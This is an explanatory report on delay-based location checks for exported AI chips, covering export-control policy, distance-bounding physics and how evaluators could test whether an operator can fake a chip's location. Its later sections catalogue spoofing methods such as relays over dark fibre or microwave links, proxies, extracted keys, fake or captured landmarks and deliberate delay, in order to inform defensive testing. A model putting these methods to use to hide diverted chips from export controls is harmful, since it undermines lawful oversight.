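# Testing whether delay-based location checks for AI chips can be spoofed

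## What is delay-based location verification, and why does it need testing?

Delay-based location verification estimates roughly where a computer chip is by timing how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time until the answer arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip cannot be far away. Interest in the method comes mainly from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, but American officials have little means of knowing where chips go after a customer abroad receives them.

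The chip's operator has the strongest motive to falsify the result, and also has possession of the chip and control of its host computer, network connection and power supply. An operator who has moved a chip to a forbidden place will want the timing to look as though the chip never left. An evaluator can find out how well a given system withstands such an operator by playing the attacker.

### Why exported chips go astray

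American rules keep the most advanced AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, from buyers in China, and some of those buyers turn to intermediaries. The ordinary sales channels make this possible. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from a scattered network of small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips, although they must inquire if a transaction raises red flags.

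The number of chips that reach China this way is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the number of diverted chips was the most important thing the hearings set out to learn, and that Huang could not or would not supply it.

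The closest available measure of the scale of chip diversion to China comes from one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained billions of dollars in financing and spent it on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips went on to China, so the billions are an upper limit on what could have been diverted through this one suspected channel, not an estimate of the whole trade.

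On 16 November 2026 the US administration issued rules that require a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Licensing screens the sale but does not track the chip afterwards. Inspectors can visit the data centre, but they can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. According to the charges, the conspirators set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

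Delay-based verification requires a signature made with a secret key inside the genuine chip, which a replica with a copied sticker cannot produce. This security and the method's low cost account for much of its appeal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

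### How one check runs

The server that asks the question, called a landmark, is a trusted machine at a known location. Its message, the challenge, contains a random number that the landmark has never used before. The chip sends back a signed reply. It signs by combining the random number with its secret key to produce a string that nobody without the key could have made, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Signed proofs like this, which show a device's identity and state to a distant party, are called attestation. The round-trip time is the time between the landmark sending the challenge and receiving the reply. The verifier, who might be a government agency, a chip vendor or an auditor, collects the timings and makes the decision.

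Suppose that an operator claims to keep a chip in a data centre in southern Malaysia. A check could then go as follows:

1. The verifier chooses one or more landmarks near the claimed location, say in Singapore.
2. A landmark generates a fresh random number, starts its clock and sends the challenge.
3. The challenge crosses the network to the data centre and passes through the operator's host computer to the chip.
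4. The chip signs the number, and the reply travels back through the host and the network.
5. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
6. The landmark repeats the exchange a number of times and passes the results to the verifier. Congestion on the network only lengthens a round trip, so the shortest one says most about distance.
7. The verifier compares that time with the acceptance threshold, the longest round-trip time it will still accept for the claimed location. If the reply came in time, the verifier accepts the claim. If not, it rejects the claim or looks into the matter by other means.

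The number has to be fresh because an operator could otherwise record an old reply and play it back from a machine close to the landmark. IAPS describes a variant in which the chip sends first and includes the current time in its message, and notes that who sends first could affect security. A verifier that relies on the chip's reported sending time has to trust a clock inside the operator's building, whereas a landmark that sends first measures both the start and end of the interval itself.

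The verifier converts time into distance by assuming a signal speed. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 km away. This maximum is called the distance bound. If the verifier is in Singapore, this bound rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, but the chip could be anywhere within 1,500 km. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

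For export control, a rough location can be enough. IAPS thinks that locating a chip wherever it is in the world needs further work, but that a narrower check, confirming only that the chip is outside a restricted country, is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

### Why not use GPS or the chip's internet address?

GPS is far more precise than delay-based methods. IAPS puts its typical error at about 3 to 100 metres, against 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay-based methods. But a GPS receiver computes its position from whatever radio signals reach it, so an operator who controls the room can feed it fake ones. IAPS estimates that this can cost as little as $200. Reception of real GPS signals is also poor inside data centres.

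Databases that match IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) to places have a different weakness, because an address belongs to a network connection and the chip may be somewhere else. An operator can put a proxy between the landmark and the chip, which is a machine whose address appears to the network as the chip's own. IAPS advises against relying only on either type of method when the operator has a real incentive to cheat.

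### The law in December 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clause of that version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks of whether anyone has illegally moved the chip to a "destination of concern", such as China. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

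The bill's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, and does not single out delay-based checks. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, counts about four options, thinks any one of them would satisfy the bill, and notes that the Commerce Department would choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (here statements by a firm, with no cryptography implied) and "ping-based" signals. It calls the ping the toughest option and describes it as a chip signalling its location when it comes online. That description would fit both a chip that merely reports its location and one whose replies are timed by a landmark, and faking the two would take an operator very different amounts of effort. Much would therefore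 depend on the Commerce Department's detailed rules.

Lawmakers are trying to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, they moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill, including the Act, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The last approval outstanding was that of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to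 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that the text could appear within days.

As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not law. McGuire thought Congress would likely pass all three measures by the end of the year. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was a little less confident, giving at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing equipment, and they may also have changed the Chip Security Act's wording since March.

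### What the two sides disagree about

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review, in a report of 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that, in Foster's telling, they reacted by saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

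Neither statement is strong evidence. The association represents companies that would bear the cost of a mandate, and Foster is recounting a conversation in support of his own bill. The two statements may not contradict each other, because Foster's account concerns only whether Nvidia could build the feature. A vendor might easily make chips that answer every challenge promptly, and a determined operator might still be able to fool the system. Engineers can directly address the "untested" part of the association's complaint by running tests, and the results would also bear on "infeasible". If the final text keeps the limit to feasible techniques, the results could also matter in law, because Commerce would need grounds for calling a method feasible.

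Specialists who favour the method have so far offered judgements of its strength. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high but class it as novel, by which they mean that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. IAPS expects it to deter most adversaries from trying to fake a location, but says that moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate it. A more precise assessment requires specifying how much manipulation is possible, by whom, and with what chance of success.

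Spoofing resistance is the property that such a test would measure: how reliably a system refuses a false location when an operator with stated powers tries to get it accepted. The basic quantity is the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of trials in which the verifier accepts a chip that is outside its permitted region. In symbols it is

P(accept | d, A, T)

where d is the chip's true distance from the permitted region, A is a description of what the attacker controls, and T is the acceptance threshold. The rate has no meaning until the evaluator fixes all three. A system might stop an operator who can only reconfigure a host computer and fail against one who also leases a fast private line. It might catch a chip 3,000 km away and miss one at 300 km.

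The evaluator also has to report false rejection, the share of trials in which the verifier rejects a chip that is where it should be, because a verifier that rejected every chip would never accept a false location but would be useless. Raising T means fewer honest operators are rejected for having slow networks, but it also gives a dishonest operator more time to fetch a reply from a chip somewhere else.

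Accuracy, meaning how close the estimated location of an honestly operated chip is to its true location, is separate from resistance to spoofing. GPS is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions but has almost no resistance to an attacker with $200 of equipment. A delay-based check that can only place a chip within 1,500 km of Singapore is far less accurate, but it may be much harder to spoof. A vendor can learn a good deal about accuracy and false rejection by timing ten thousand honestly operated chips, but measuring the false acceptance rate requires someone to move a chip out of its permitted region and try to pass the check.

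## What can the speed of light prove about where a chip is?

The distance bound comes from physics. It does not show where within that distance the chip is, and a slow reply proves nothing about distance. Both limits also come from physics, so better engineering cannot remove them.

Cryptographers call this technique distance bounding. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in the early 1990s to stop relay attacks, in which a thief forwards messages between, for example, a shop's card reader and a contactless card far away. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists payment cards, wireless car keys and access badges among the targets. Cryptography alone does not stop the thief, because the answer comes from the genuine card and the thief forwards it unchanged. But forwarding takes time, and Hancke and Kuhn's *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005) uses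 the time a reply takes to calculate the maximum distance to the card.

### Deriving the distance bound

Suppose that a chip is r kilometres from a landmark. The challenge has to travel at least r kilometres to reach the chip, and the reply has to travel at least r kilometres back. Let v be the highest speed at which any signal could have made the journey. Each leg then takes at least r/v. The chip also needs some time to read the challenge and sign it. Let p be the shortest time in which a genuine chip could possibly do this. The round-trip time t therefore satisfies

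t ≥ 2r/v + p

and rearranging this gives the distance bound:

r ≤ v × (t − p) ÷ 2

The earlier figure of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply left out the signing time, which amounts to setting p to zero. This is always safe, but if the verifier knows that the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign, the bound tightens to 1,350 km.

The value of p must be the shortest possible processing time, not the usual one. Suppose that signing normally takes 3 milliseconds, but an operator can cut it to 1 by overclocking the chip (running it faster than its rated speed). If the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds, 2 milliseconds of travel time go uncounted, and the resulting bound is 300 km too short. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) warns of this problem with contactless cards and notes that cautious designers keep the messages tiny and the computation light while the clock is running.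 Cards need far more precise timing than chips do. According to *GDB* (2010), a nanosecond of processing time corresponds to about 15 centimetres. For a chip in another country, the natural unit is the millisecond, which corresponds to 150 km.

The derivation also assumes that the chip cannot answer before it receives the challenge. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) explains that a dishonest device can appear closer by replying early. Making the challenge a long random number prevents this because the operator has no realistic chance of guessing it. The landmark's clock and recorded position must also be correct. Hancke and Kuhn say in a summary of their protocol that the bound applies to whoever holds the secret key, so it would no longer apply to the chip if the operator copied the key into another device near the landmark.

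### Which speed should the verifier assume?

Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, but only about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. Most long-distance internet traffic runs through fibre, so the lower speed seems a natural choice, and it makes every distance bound a third smaller. IAPS uses the fibre speed for its main calculations but offers the vacuum speed as an alternative in case operators have faster links. The IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft on attesting a device's location, also gives the fibre speed.

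But the bound is a proof only if nothing could have carried the messages faster than v. *Distance-Bounding Attacks in Wireless Networks* (2006) describes an attack on a verifier that times sound waves. The attackers put a device beside each party and forward the messages between the two devices at the speed of light. The challenge arrives long before sound could have carried it, so the verifier calculates that the other party is much closer than it is. A verifier who assumes the messages travel through glass fibre could make a smaller error of the same kind. If the operator has a link that runs at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip that appears to be within 1,000 km could be almost 1,500 km away.

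Microwave links can come close to the minimum delay that the speed of light allows. Radio signals travel through air at almost exactly the vacuum speed, and a chain of microwave towers can follow a nearly straight line, while buried cable has to wind around obstacles. Financial traders have paid for many of these chains between Chicago and the New York area. According to *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015), microwave cut the round trip on that route to 8.5 milliseconds, only 0.6 more than light would need in a vacuum. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Abdu Jyothi and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of about 20 hops between New Jersey and Chicago that comes within 1% of the speed-of-light limit.

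Microwave links carry much less data than fibre and lose more messages in bad weather, but neither weakness would protect a verifier. A challenge and its reply contain very little data, and the verifier uses the shortest of several round trips, so an operator doesn't need all of them to succeed.

Light travels at similar speeds in hollow-core fibre, where it passes through air inside a glass tube. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*, give a figure equivalent to about 299 km per millisecond, which cuts the delay by 31% compared with ordinary fibre. Microsoft Azure's *How hollow core fiber is accelerating AI* gives the same advantage as a 47% increase in speed. Saber and Jiang report that Microsoft has more than 1,200 km in live use and was aiming for 15,000 km by late 2026, and that the manufacturer YOFC and China Mobile have deployed commercial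 links in China. Hollow-core cables still follow the same winding routes as other cables, so over a long distance they fall short of the straight-line limit, but a verifier cannot tell what kind of cable the operator has or how straight it is.

The vacuum speed is therefore the cautious choice, but it gives a looser bound on the chip's distance. IAPS gives the example of a landmark in Osaka and an honestly operated chip in Tokyo. The average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds. At the fibre speed, this puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. At the vacuum speed, the same delay gives a bound of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier can no longer rule out Shanghai.

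After some experiments with real timings, IAPS suggests that a check at the vacuum speed might fail to clear an honest chip in more than half of cases. One reason is that ordinary networks are much slower than the physical limit. Bhattacherjee and colleagues cite measurements in which internet round trips took three to four times as long as light would need over the shortest path. They also calculated that even perfect use of all the known fibre routes in one dataset would leave delays at 1.93 times the physical minimum. The slower speed of light in glass accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and detours account for the rest.

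A verifier could decide from the geography that the speed of light in fibre is a good enough limit. Microwave hops reach about 100 km at most, and an operator seems unlikely to build a line of towers across the East China Sea to save 2 or 3 milliseconds. That may be a sensible judgement about what a smuggler can afford, but it is not a proof from physics, and the verifier would have to revisit it as faster links spread.

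### Why a slow reply proves nothing

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald writes that officials who time a chip's reply "can rule out that the chip is further away". They cannot rule out that it is closer, because an operator can delay a reply for as long as they like and ordinary networks also add delay. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to a server in New York travelled 11,050 km, by way of Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

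The delays can be so irregular that they bear almost no relation to distance. In IAPS's figures, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds. Between Seoul and Bratislava it takes about 349, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. The speed-of-light bound remains true for both, because it only gives a maximum distance, but any reply slower than about 133 milliseconds is consistent with a chip anywhere in the world. A signal at the vacuum speed of light would take that long to travel 20,000 km and back, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart along the surface.

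This asymmetry helps the verifier if the rules put the burden of proof on the operator. IAPS recommends that the verifier treat a chip as one that might be in a restricted place if its reply takes longer than a set time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a restricted location when the measurements can't rule that out. Under such a rule, slowing a reply down only makes the check harder to pass.

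AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) goes a little further and suggests that deliberate slowing could itself be a warning sign, because it would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. But a wide range is limited evidence of deliberate slowing, because a congested or badly routed network also produces one, and the Seoul–Shanghai figure shows how bad ordinary routes can be. In IAPS's own example of a smuggled chip, a reply from Shanghai to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a bound of 4,848 km even at the fibre speed. IAPS concludes only that the verifier cannot exclude China and should investigate further.

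### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's distance bound defines a disc on the map, centred on that landmark. If the assumptions hold, the chip is somewhere in the area where all the discs overlap. For example, if two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and have bounds of 700 km and 600 km, the overlap is a lens 300 km wide at its middle and about 830 km from tip to tip, which is a smaller area than either disc.

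Adding a landmark can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a landmark with a slow connection does no harm, even though its disc is huge. If two discs do not overlap, the chip cannot have produced both replies under the verifier's assumptions. A landmark's clock may be off, signals may have travelled faster than the verifier assumed, or two devices may hold the same key.

The overlap proves that a chip is inside a permitted region only if all of the overlap lies in that region. IAPS mentions an operator with a chip in Kaliningrad, in Russia, who claims that it is in Gdańsk, in Poland, about 100 km away. By adding delay, the operator can easily enlarge the overlap until it covers both cities, so checking only whether the chip could be in Gdańsk would not expose the false claim. It is more useful to check whether the chip could be in Russia, because added delay can never remove Russia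 from the overlap.

Many location systems instead calculate a best guess at the chip's position. O'Gara and colleagues describe some methods that use past measurements to find the location most likely to produce the observed delays, and others that find the point that best fits a set of estimated distances. A best guess is usually more precise than an overlap of discs, but it relies on longer delays as evidence of greater distances. An operator can therefore push the guess away from certain landmarks by delaying only the replies to them. With the disc method, the same delays would only enlarge some of the discs, and the overlap would still contain the true location.

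Some designs offer more than a guess about a chip's location but less than a proof. An unsigned document also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which builds on the IAPS paper, outlines one of them. Landmarks measure how long messages take to travel between them over known distances. A curve is then fitted to these measurements to give a maximum distance for each delay, placed so that about 95% of the observations fall below it. This maximum is not a strict bound, because about 5% of the landmarks' own measurements exceed it even without an attack.

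Avellar and Grunewald write that an operator could make a chip appear to be somewhere else by shortening its response times with dark fibre, which is spare cable leased for private use. Dark fibre avoids congestion and roundabout public routes, so its delays can be much lower than a curve based on ordinary internet traffic would predict. But a signal in the fibre travels at about 200 km per millisecond, which is slower than light in a vacuum, so its delay cannot fall below the minimum calculated from the vacuum speed.

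### Ruling out a forbidden area

For export control, the verifier mainly needs to know that a chip is not in a forbidden area. Let D be the distance from a landmark to the nearest point of that area. A chip anywhere in the area needs at least 2D/v for the signal to travel out and back, plus at least p to sign. The landmark therefore rules out the area only if even the fastest possible reply from there would miss the acceptance threshold T:

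T − p < 2D/v

*Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025) also expresses the underlying bound as a time limit of twice the distance divided by the speed of light, plus the device's estimated processing time. This estimate must not exceed the fastest processing time an operator could achieve, or a chip beyond that distance could still respond within the limit.

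D has to be the distance from the landmark, where the clock is, to the nearest forbidden point. From Singapore, for instance, the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km away, much closer than Hong Kong, so a threshold that just excludes Hong Kong would let through a fast enough reply from Hainan. With several landmarks, no single one has to exclude the whole forbidden area, as long as every point in it is too far from at least one landmark that received a reply in time.

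Suppose a landmark is beside a data centre 2,500 km from the forbidden area. The threshold, 2D/v, is 5,000 ÷ 300, or about 17 milliseconds, at the vacuum speed, and 5,000 ÷ 200, or 25 milliseconds, at the fibre speed. An honest chip in the data centre should easily answer within 17 milliseconds, even on a busy network, so the verifier can use the more cautious threshold. If the verifier chose 25 milliseconds instead, an operator with a near-vacuum link could pass from up to 3,750 km away, which is 1,250 km inside the forbidden area.

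If the landmark is 150 km from a border, the limit falls to 300 ÷ 300, or 1.0 millisecond, at the vacuum speed, and to 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5 milliseconds, in fibre. If 40 km of cable connects the landmark to an honest data centre, the signal spends 0.4 milliseconds in the cable. That leaves 0.6 milliseconds of the vacuum limit for every router on the way, the host computer, and any signing time above the minimum. An error of half a millisecond in p, which would hardly matter in the first example, now moves the bound by 75 km, half the distance to the border. Some sites would be harder still. For example, a landmark in Gdańsk would need its answer within about 0.67 milliseconds to rule out the city of Kaliningrad.

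The measurements that Bhattacherjee and colleagues cite give a rough idea of how close the data centre must be. If an honest round trip takes three to four times as long as light would need, the reply will arrive in time only if the data centre is no farther from the landmark than about a quarter to a third of D. That is about 600 to 850 km in the first example and 40 to 50 km in the second.

### Why a relay through an approved site does not escape the condition

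Suppose an operator keeps a server at the approved data centre and moves the chip into the forbidden area, 2,500 km away. When a challenge arrives, the server forwards it to the chip, waits for the signed reply and sends that back to the landmark. The signature is genuine, and on the network the reply appears to come from the approved data centre.

The server lacks the chip's key and cannot get the random number in advance, so it cannot produce the reply itself. The challenge has to travel to the chip, and the reply has to travel back. Going through the approved site is at least as long as going directly from the landmark to the chip, because two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. The round trip is therefore still at least 2D, and the reply takes at least 2D/v + p. In this example, that is about 17 milliseconds over a perfect link at the vacuum speed of light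 and at least 25 over ordinary fibre, plus the signing time in each case.

The approved site does help the operator, because its server can be close to the landmark. Only a short stretch of the route then uses the public internet, and a fast private link covers the rest. This can bring the delay down towards the physical minimum, but not below it.

A relay can still succeed if the threshold leaves room for its added delay. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* points out that timing detects unexpected delay, not relays themselves. This report uses "hidden relay distance" to mean the longest relay whose added delay still fits under the threshold. If the verifier in the first example accepts replies of up to 10 milliseconds and sets p to zero, the chip could be as much as 1,500 km from the landmark, perhaps in a third country, but it could not be in the forbidden area. For the landmark near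 the border, the 1-millisecond threshold leaves no spare distance. If the verifier there raises the threshold to 3 milliseconds to stop rejecting honest chips on slow networks, the bound grows to 450 km, and a relay could reach a chip 300 km beyond the border.

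## In what ways could a chip's reported location be falsified?

A verifier can miss a moved chip only if the distance bound is true but does not exclude the chip's real location, if the bound is false, or if nobody answered and there is no bound. A relay whose delay stays under the acceptance threshold exploits the first case, since all the bound's assumptions still hold. Other attacks cause the second by making one of those assumptions false. The crudest attack causes the third by avoiding the measurement altogether. An evaluator can check a test plan against these three cases.

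The bound holds under five conditions. The chip in question must have made the reply, and must have made it after the challenge left the landmark. The landmark must be genuine, with an accurate clock and a correctly recorded position. No signal can have travelled faster than the assumed speed v, and the chip must have taken at least the assumed minimum time p to sign. If v is set high enough and p low enough, no operator can break the last two conditions. Whether the other three hold depends on the system's design and on what the operator controls.

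Researchers usually assume a powerful operator. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a location check over a 5G mobile network, assumes an operator who controls the host software, the network, the power and the physical surroundings, and who can delay, drop, replay or relay any message. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which concerns cloud providers that lie about where they run a customer's machine, adds dark fibre and subcontractors' data centres to the operator's resources. But *5G CATS* also assumes that the chip package resists tampering and that the chip's owner does not run the base station. A test plan has to cover cases where those assumptions fail.

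### Adding delay

An operator who controls the host computer or the network can delay messages or send them by a longer route. This increases the measured time and so raises the upper limit on the chip's distance, but the limit remains true. The main danger is therefore to systems that estimate the chip's most likely location. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delay moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and smaller moves were more likely to go undetected.

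The operator has to know where the landmarks are to steer the estimate towards a particular place, because slowing every reply equally only makes the estimate vaguer. In an example from IAPS, an operator in South Africa holds chips registered in Canada. An estimate vague enough to cover both countries would look suspicious.

A hard time limit defeats delay added during a check, but an operator can also add delay earlier, when the limit is being set. Some verifiers set the acceptance threshold by timing honest chips at the site. If an operator slows those measurements, the threshold rises, which gives a relay more time to respond in later checks. Rajaraman and colleagues set a threshold this way for each 5G cell, and leave open how to prevent the chip's owner from interfering. The defence is to calibrate on equipment that the operator cannot influence, or to derive the threshold from geography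 and the speed of light.

### Why an ordinary ping is not enough

Ping is a network tool that sends a small message to an address and times the echo. The echo does not depend on a secret, so it does not prove which machine replied, or that the reply was sent after the message arrived. An operator who controls the host or part of the route can therefore make the measured time shorter than the real distance allows. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) reports that an adversary can shorten these times arbitrarily, which researchers had thought infeasible. By shortening some times and lengthening others, an adversary can make plain delay-based geolocation report a position close to a chosen place. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) says the reported position can be within a few tens of kilometres of that place, while *Internet Location Verification*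 gives a figure of within 100 km.

The bound holds only if the chip itself produces the reply and does so after the landmark sends the challenge. The attack breaks both conditions. Requiring the chip to sign a fresh random number from the landmark restores them, because producing the reply then takes both the chip's key and a number the landmark has only just released.

A fresh but unsigned response does not identify who produced it. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) describes a way to time responses to an unpredictable public value, and notes that its guarantee does not attribute the answer to a named party or rule out relaying.

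### Relays

To relay a chip's replies, an operator needs equipment near the landmark and a link from there to the chip. All five conditions of the bound still hold, so better cryptography does not help. The link adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip for every kilometre of fibre. To detect this delay, the verifier needs a threshold only slightly above the fastest honest reply time.

The cost of the link would hardly deter an operator with tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. IAPS estimates that a single strand of dark fibre rents for $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. Many potential adversaries probably have such lines already and could add the traffic at negligible cost.

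Much of the research on delay-based geolocation nevertheless assumes, often without saying so, that adversaries have no such links. IAPS quotes an exception, Gondree and Peterson (2013), who acknowledge that their method requires remote sites to have no private network much better than the internet.

### Proxies and VPNs

An operator can change the network address that the landmark receives by using a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel whose traffic emerges onto the internet somewhere else. This requires only a machine, or a rented connection, in the permitted region. If that machine can answer by itself, the landmark measures the distance to the machine instead of the chip. If the answer requires the chip's key, the machine can only act as a relay. The defence is to ignore the address and time only replies that the chip has signed.

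Abdou and van Oorschot describe a weaker defence for web browsers, which have no secret key in hardware. Each timed message carries a small computational puzzle. A VPN server can forward the puzzle to the distant user, which takes time, or solve it on the user's behalf. If many users cheat through the same server, the puzzles queue up and add delay. A server working for a single user could presumably keep up, but it could not produce a signature without the key.

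A proxy can still falsify a chip's location when the verifier identifies one machine and times another. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) identifies a rented chip by the pattern of its memory-access times and records network timings in the same certificate. It argues that this stops relays because a proxy cannot reproduce the pattern. But the timed reply does not appear to contain the pattern. For one Nvidia B200, the fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds and came from an open network port, whereas one full reading of the chip's memory layout takes about 2.5 seconds. The chip could therefore be far from the machine that answered.

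### Copied keys

Someone could falsify a chip's location by putting a copy of its key on a second device beside the landmark. The measured delay would be short and genuine, but the distance bound it gives would apply to that device and not to the chip, so better timing would not expose the fraud. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key extraction the main security issue for location checks of this kind.

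The operator needs physical access to the chip, which an owner has, and the skill to extract the key. The defence has to be in the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection of the key, while Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying the chip by its physical characteristics instead of by a key.

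### False and captured landmarks

In some designs, the chip times its own exchange with a landmark and then reports whether it is in a permitted area. This protects the owner's privacy but gives the operator a chance to impersonate the landmark. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says that an operator inside a private data centre can imitate the Google servers that a chip is trying to reach. The chip will then calculate that it is 5 milliseconds from one of them, because it has measured a real delay to a machine that is not where its records place it. Best proposes authenticating the landmark's messages as well.

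To capture a real landmark, the operator must break into it, over the network or in person. The operator can then alter the clock or the reported times, so the bound no longer reflects distance. Using many well-protected landmarks limits the damage. An accidental error can have a similar effect. One of the 169 network probes that Alpay and Alpay used for the B200 reported a physically impossible time because its registered position was wrong.

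A location check can be designed so that imitating a landmark also requires relaying the chip's traffic through the real one. In *5G CATS* the landmark is a base station, and an operator in a restricted country could set up a fake one that broadcasts an approved station's identity. The verifier would compare the chip's report with the mobile carrier's records. To appear in those records, the operator would have to send the chip's traffic through the real station, which would add delay. Rajaraman and colleagues specify this comparison but have not simulated it.

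### Not answering

An operator can also block the messages or switch the chip off, which leaves no delay to measure and so no bound on the chip's distance. IAPS distinguishes covert adversaries, who want to avoid being caught, from open ones, who do not mind. A covert operator has to keep answering, but an open one may find it easiest not to.

A chip can also fail to reply for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot reply, so the method cannot detect diversion before installation. The verifier needs a deadline for the next valid reply and a consequence for missing it, such as an inspection.

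In Rajaraman and colleagues' design, a chip that passes a location check receives a signed permission to compute, which they call a lease. A circuit in the chip package halts computation when the lease runs out and restarts it when the chip passes another check. PowerCATS, an earlier design that sends its timing signals over power lines, instead erases a key after a failed check, so a single slow reply could permanently disable a compliant chip. With leases, a chip can recover from a failed check, but the design works only if the operator cannot tamper with the circuit, and a long network outage would stop compliant chips too.

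### How these attacks match the standard names

Distance-bounding research calls the device whose distance it measures the prover. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, describe four types of attack:

- **Distance fraud:** a dishonest prover, acting alone, appears to be at a different distance.
- **Mafia fraud:** an outside attacker makes an honest prover appear closer by interfering with its messages.
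- **Terrorist fraud:** a dishonest prover gets help from an accomplice near the landmark, without giving the accomplice its long-term key.
- **Distance hijacking:** a dishonest prover exploits an honest prover's replies to appear closer.

Relaying a challenge, or forwarding it through a proxy, is mafia fraud because the chip follows the protocol and so counts as an honest prover, even if the operator owns it. Answering an unauthenticated challenge early is distance fraud, and so is adding delay to distort a best-guess location estimate. Terrorist fraud would require a chip that helps to cheat, for instance because the operator has altered its firmware. The usual countermeasure ensures that a prover can't help an accomplice without in effect giving the accomplice its key, which the prover is assumed to be unwilling to do. That would not deter an operator whose accomplice is another machine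 in the same company.

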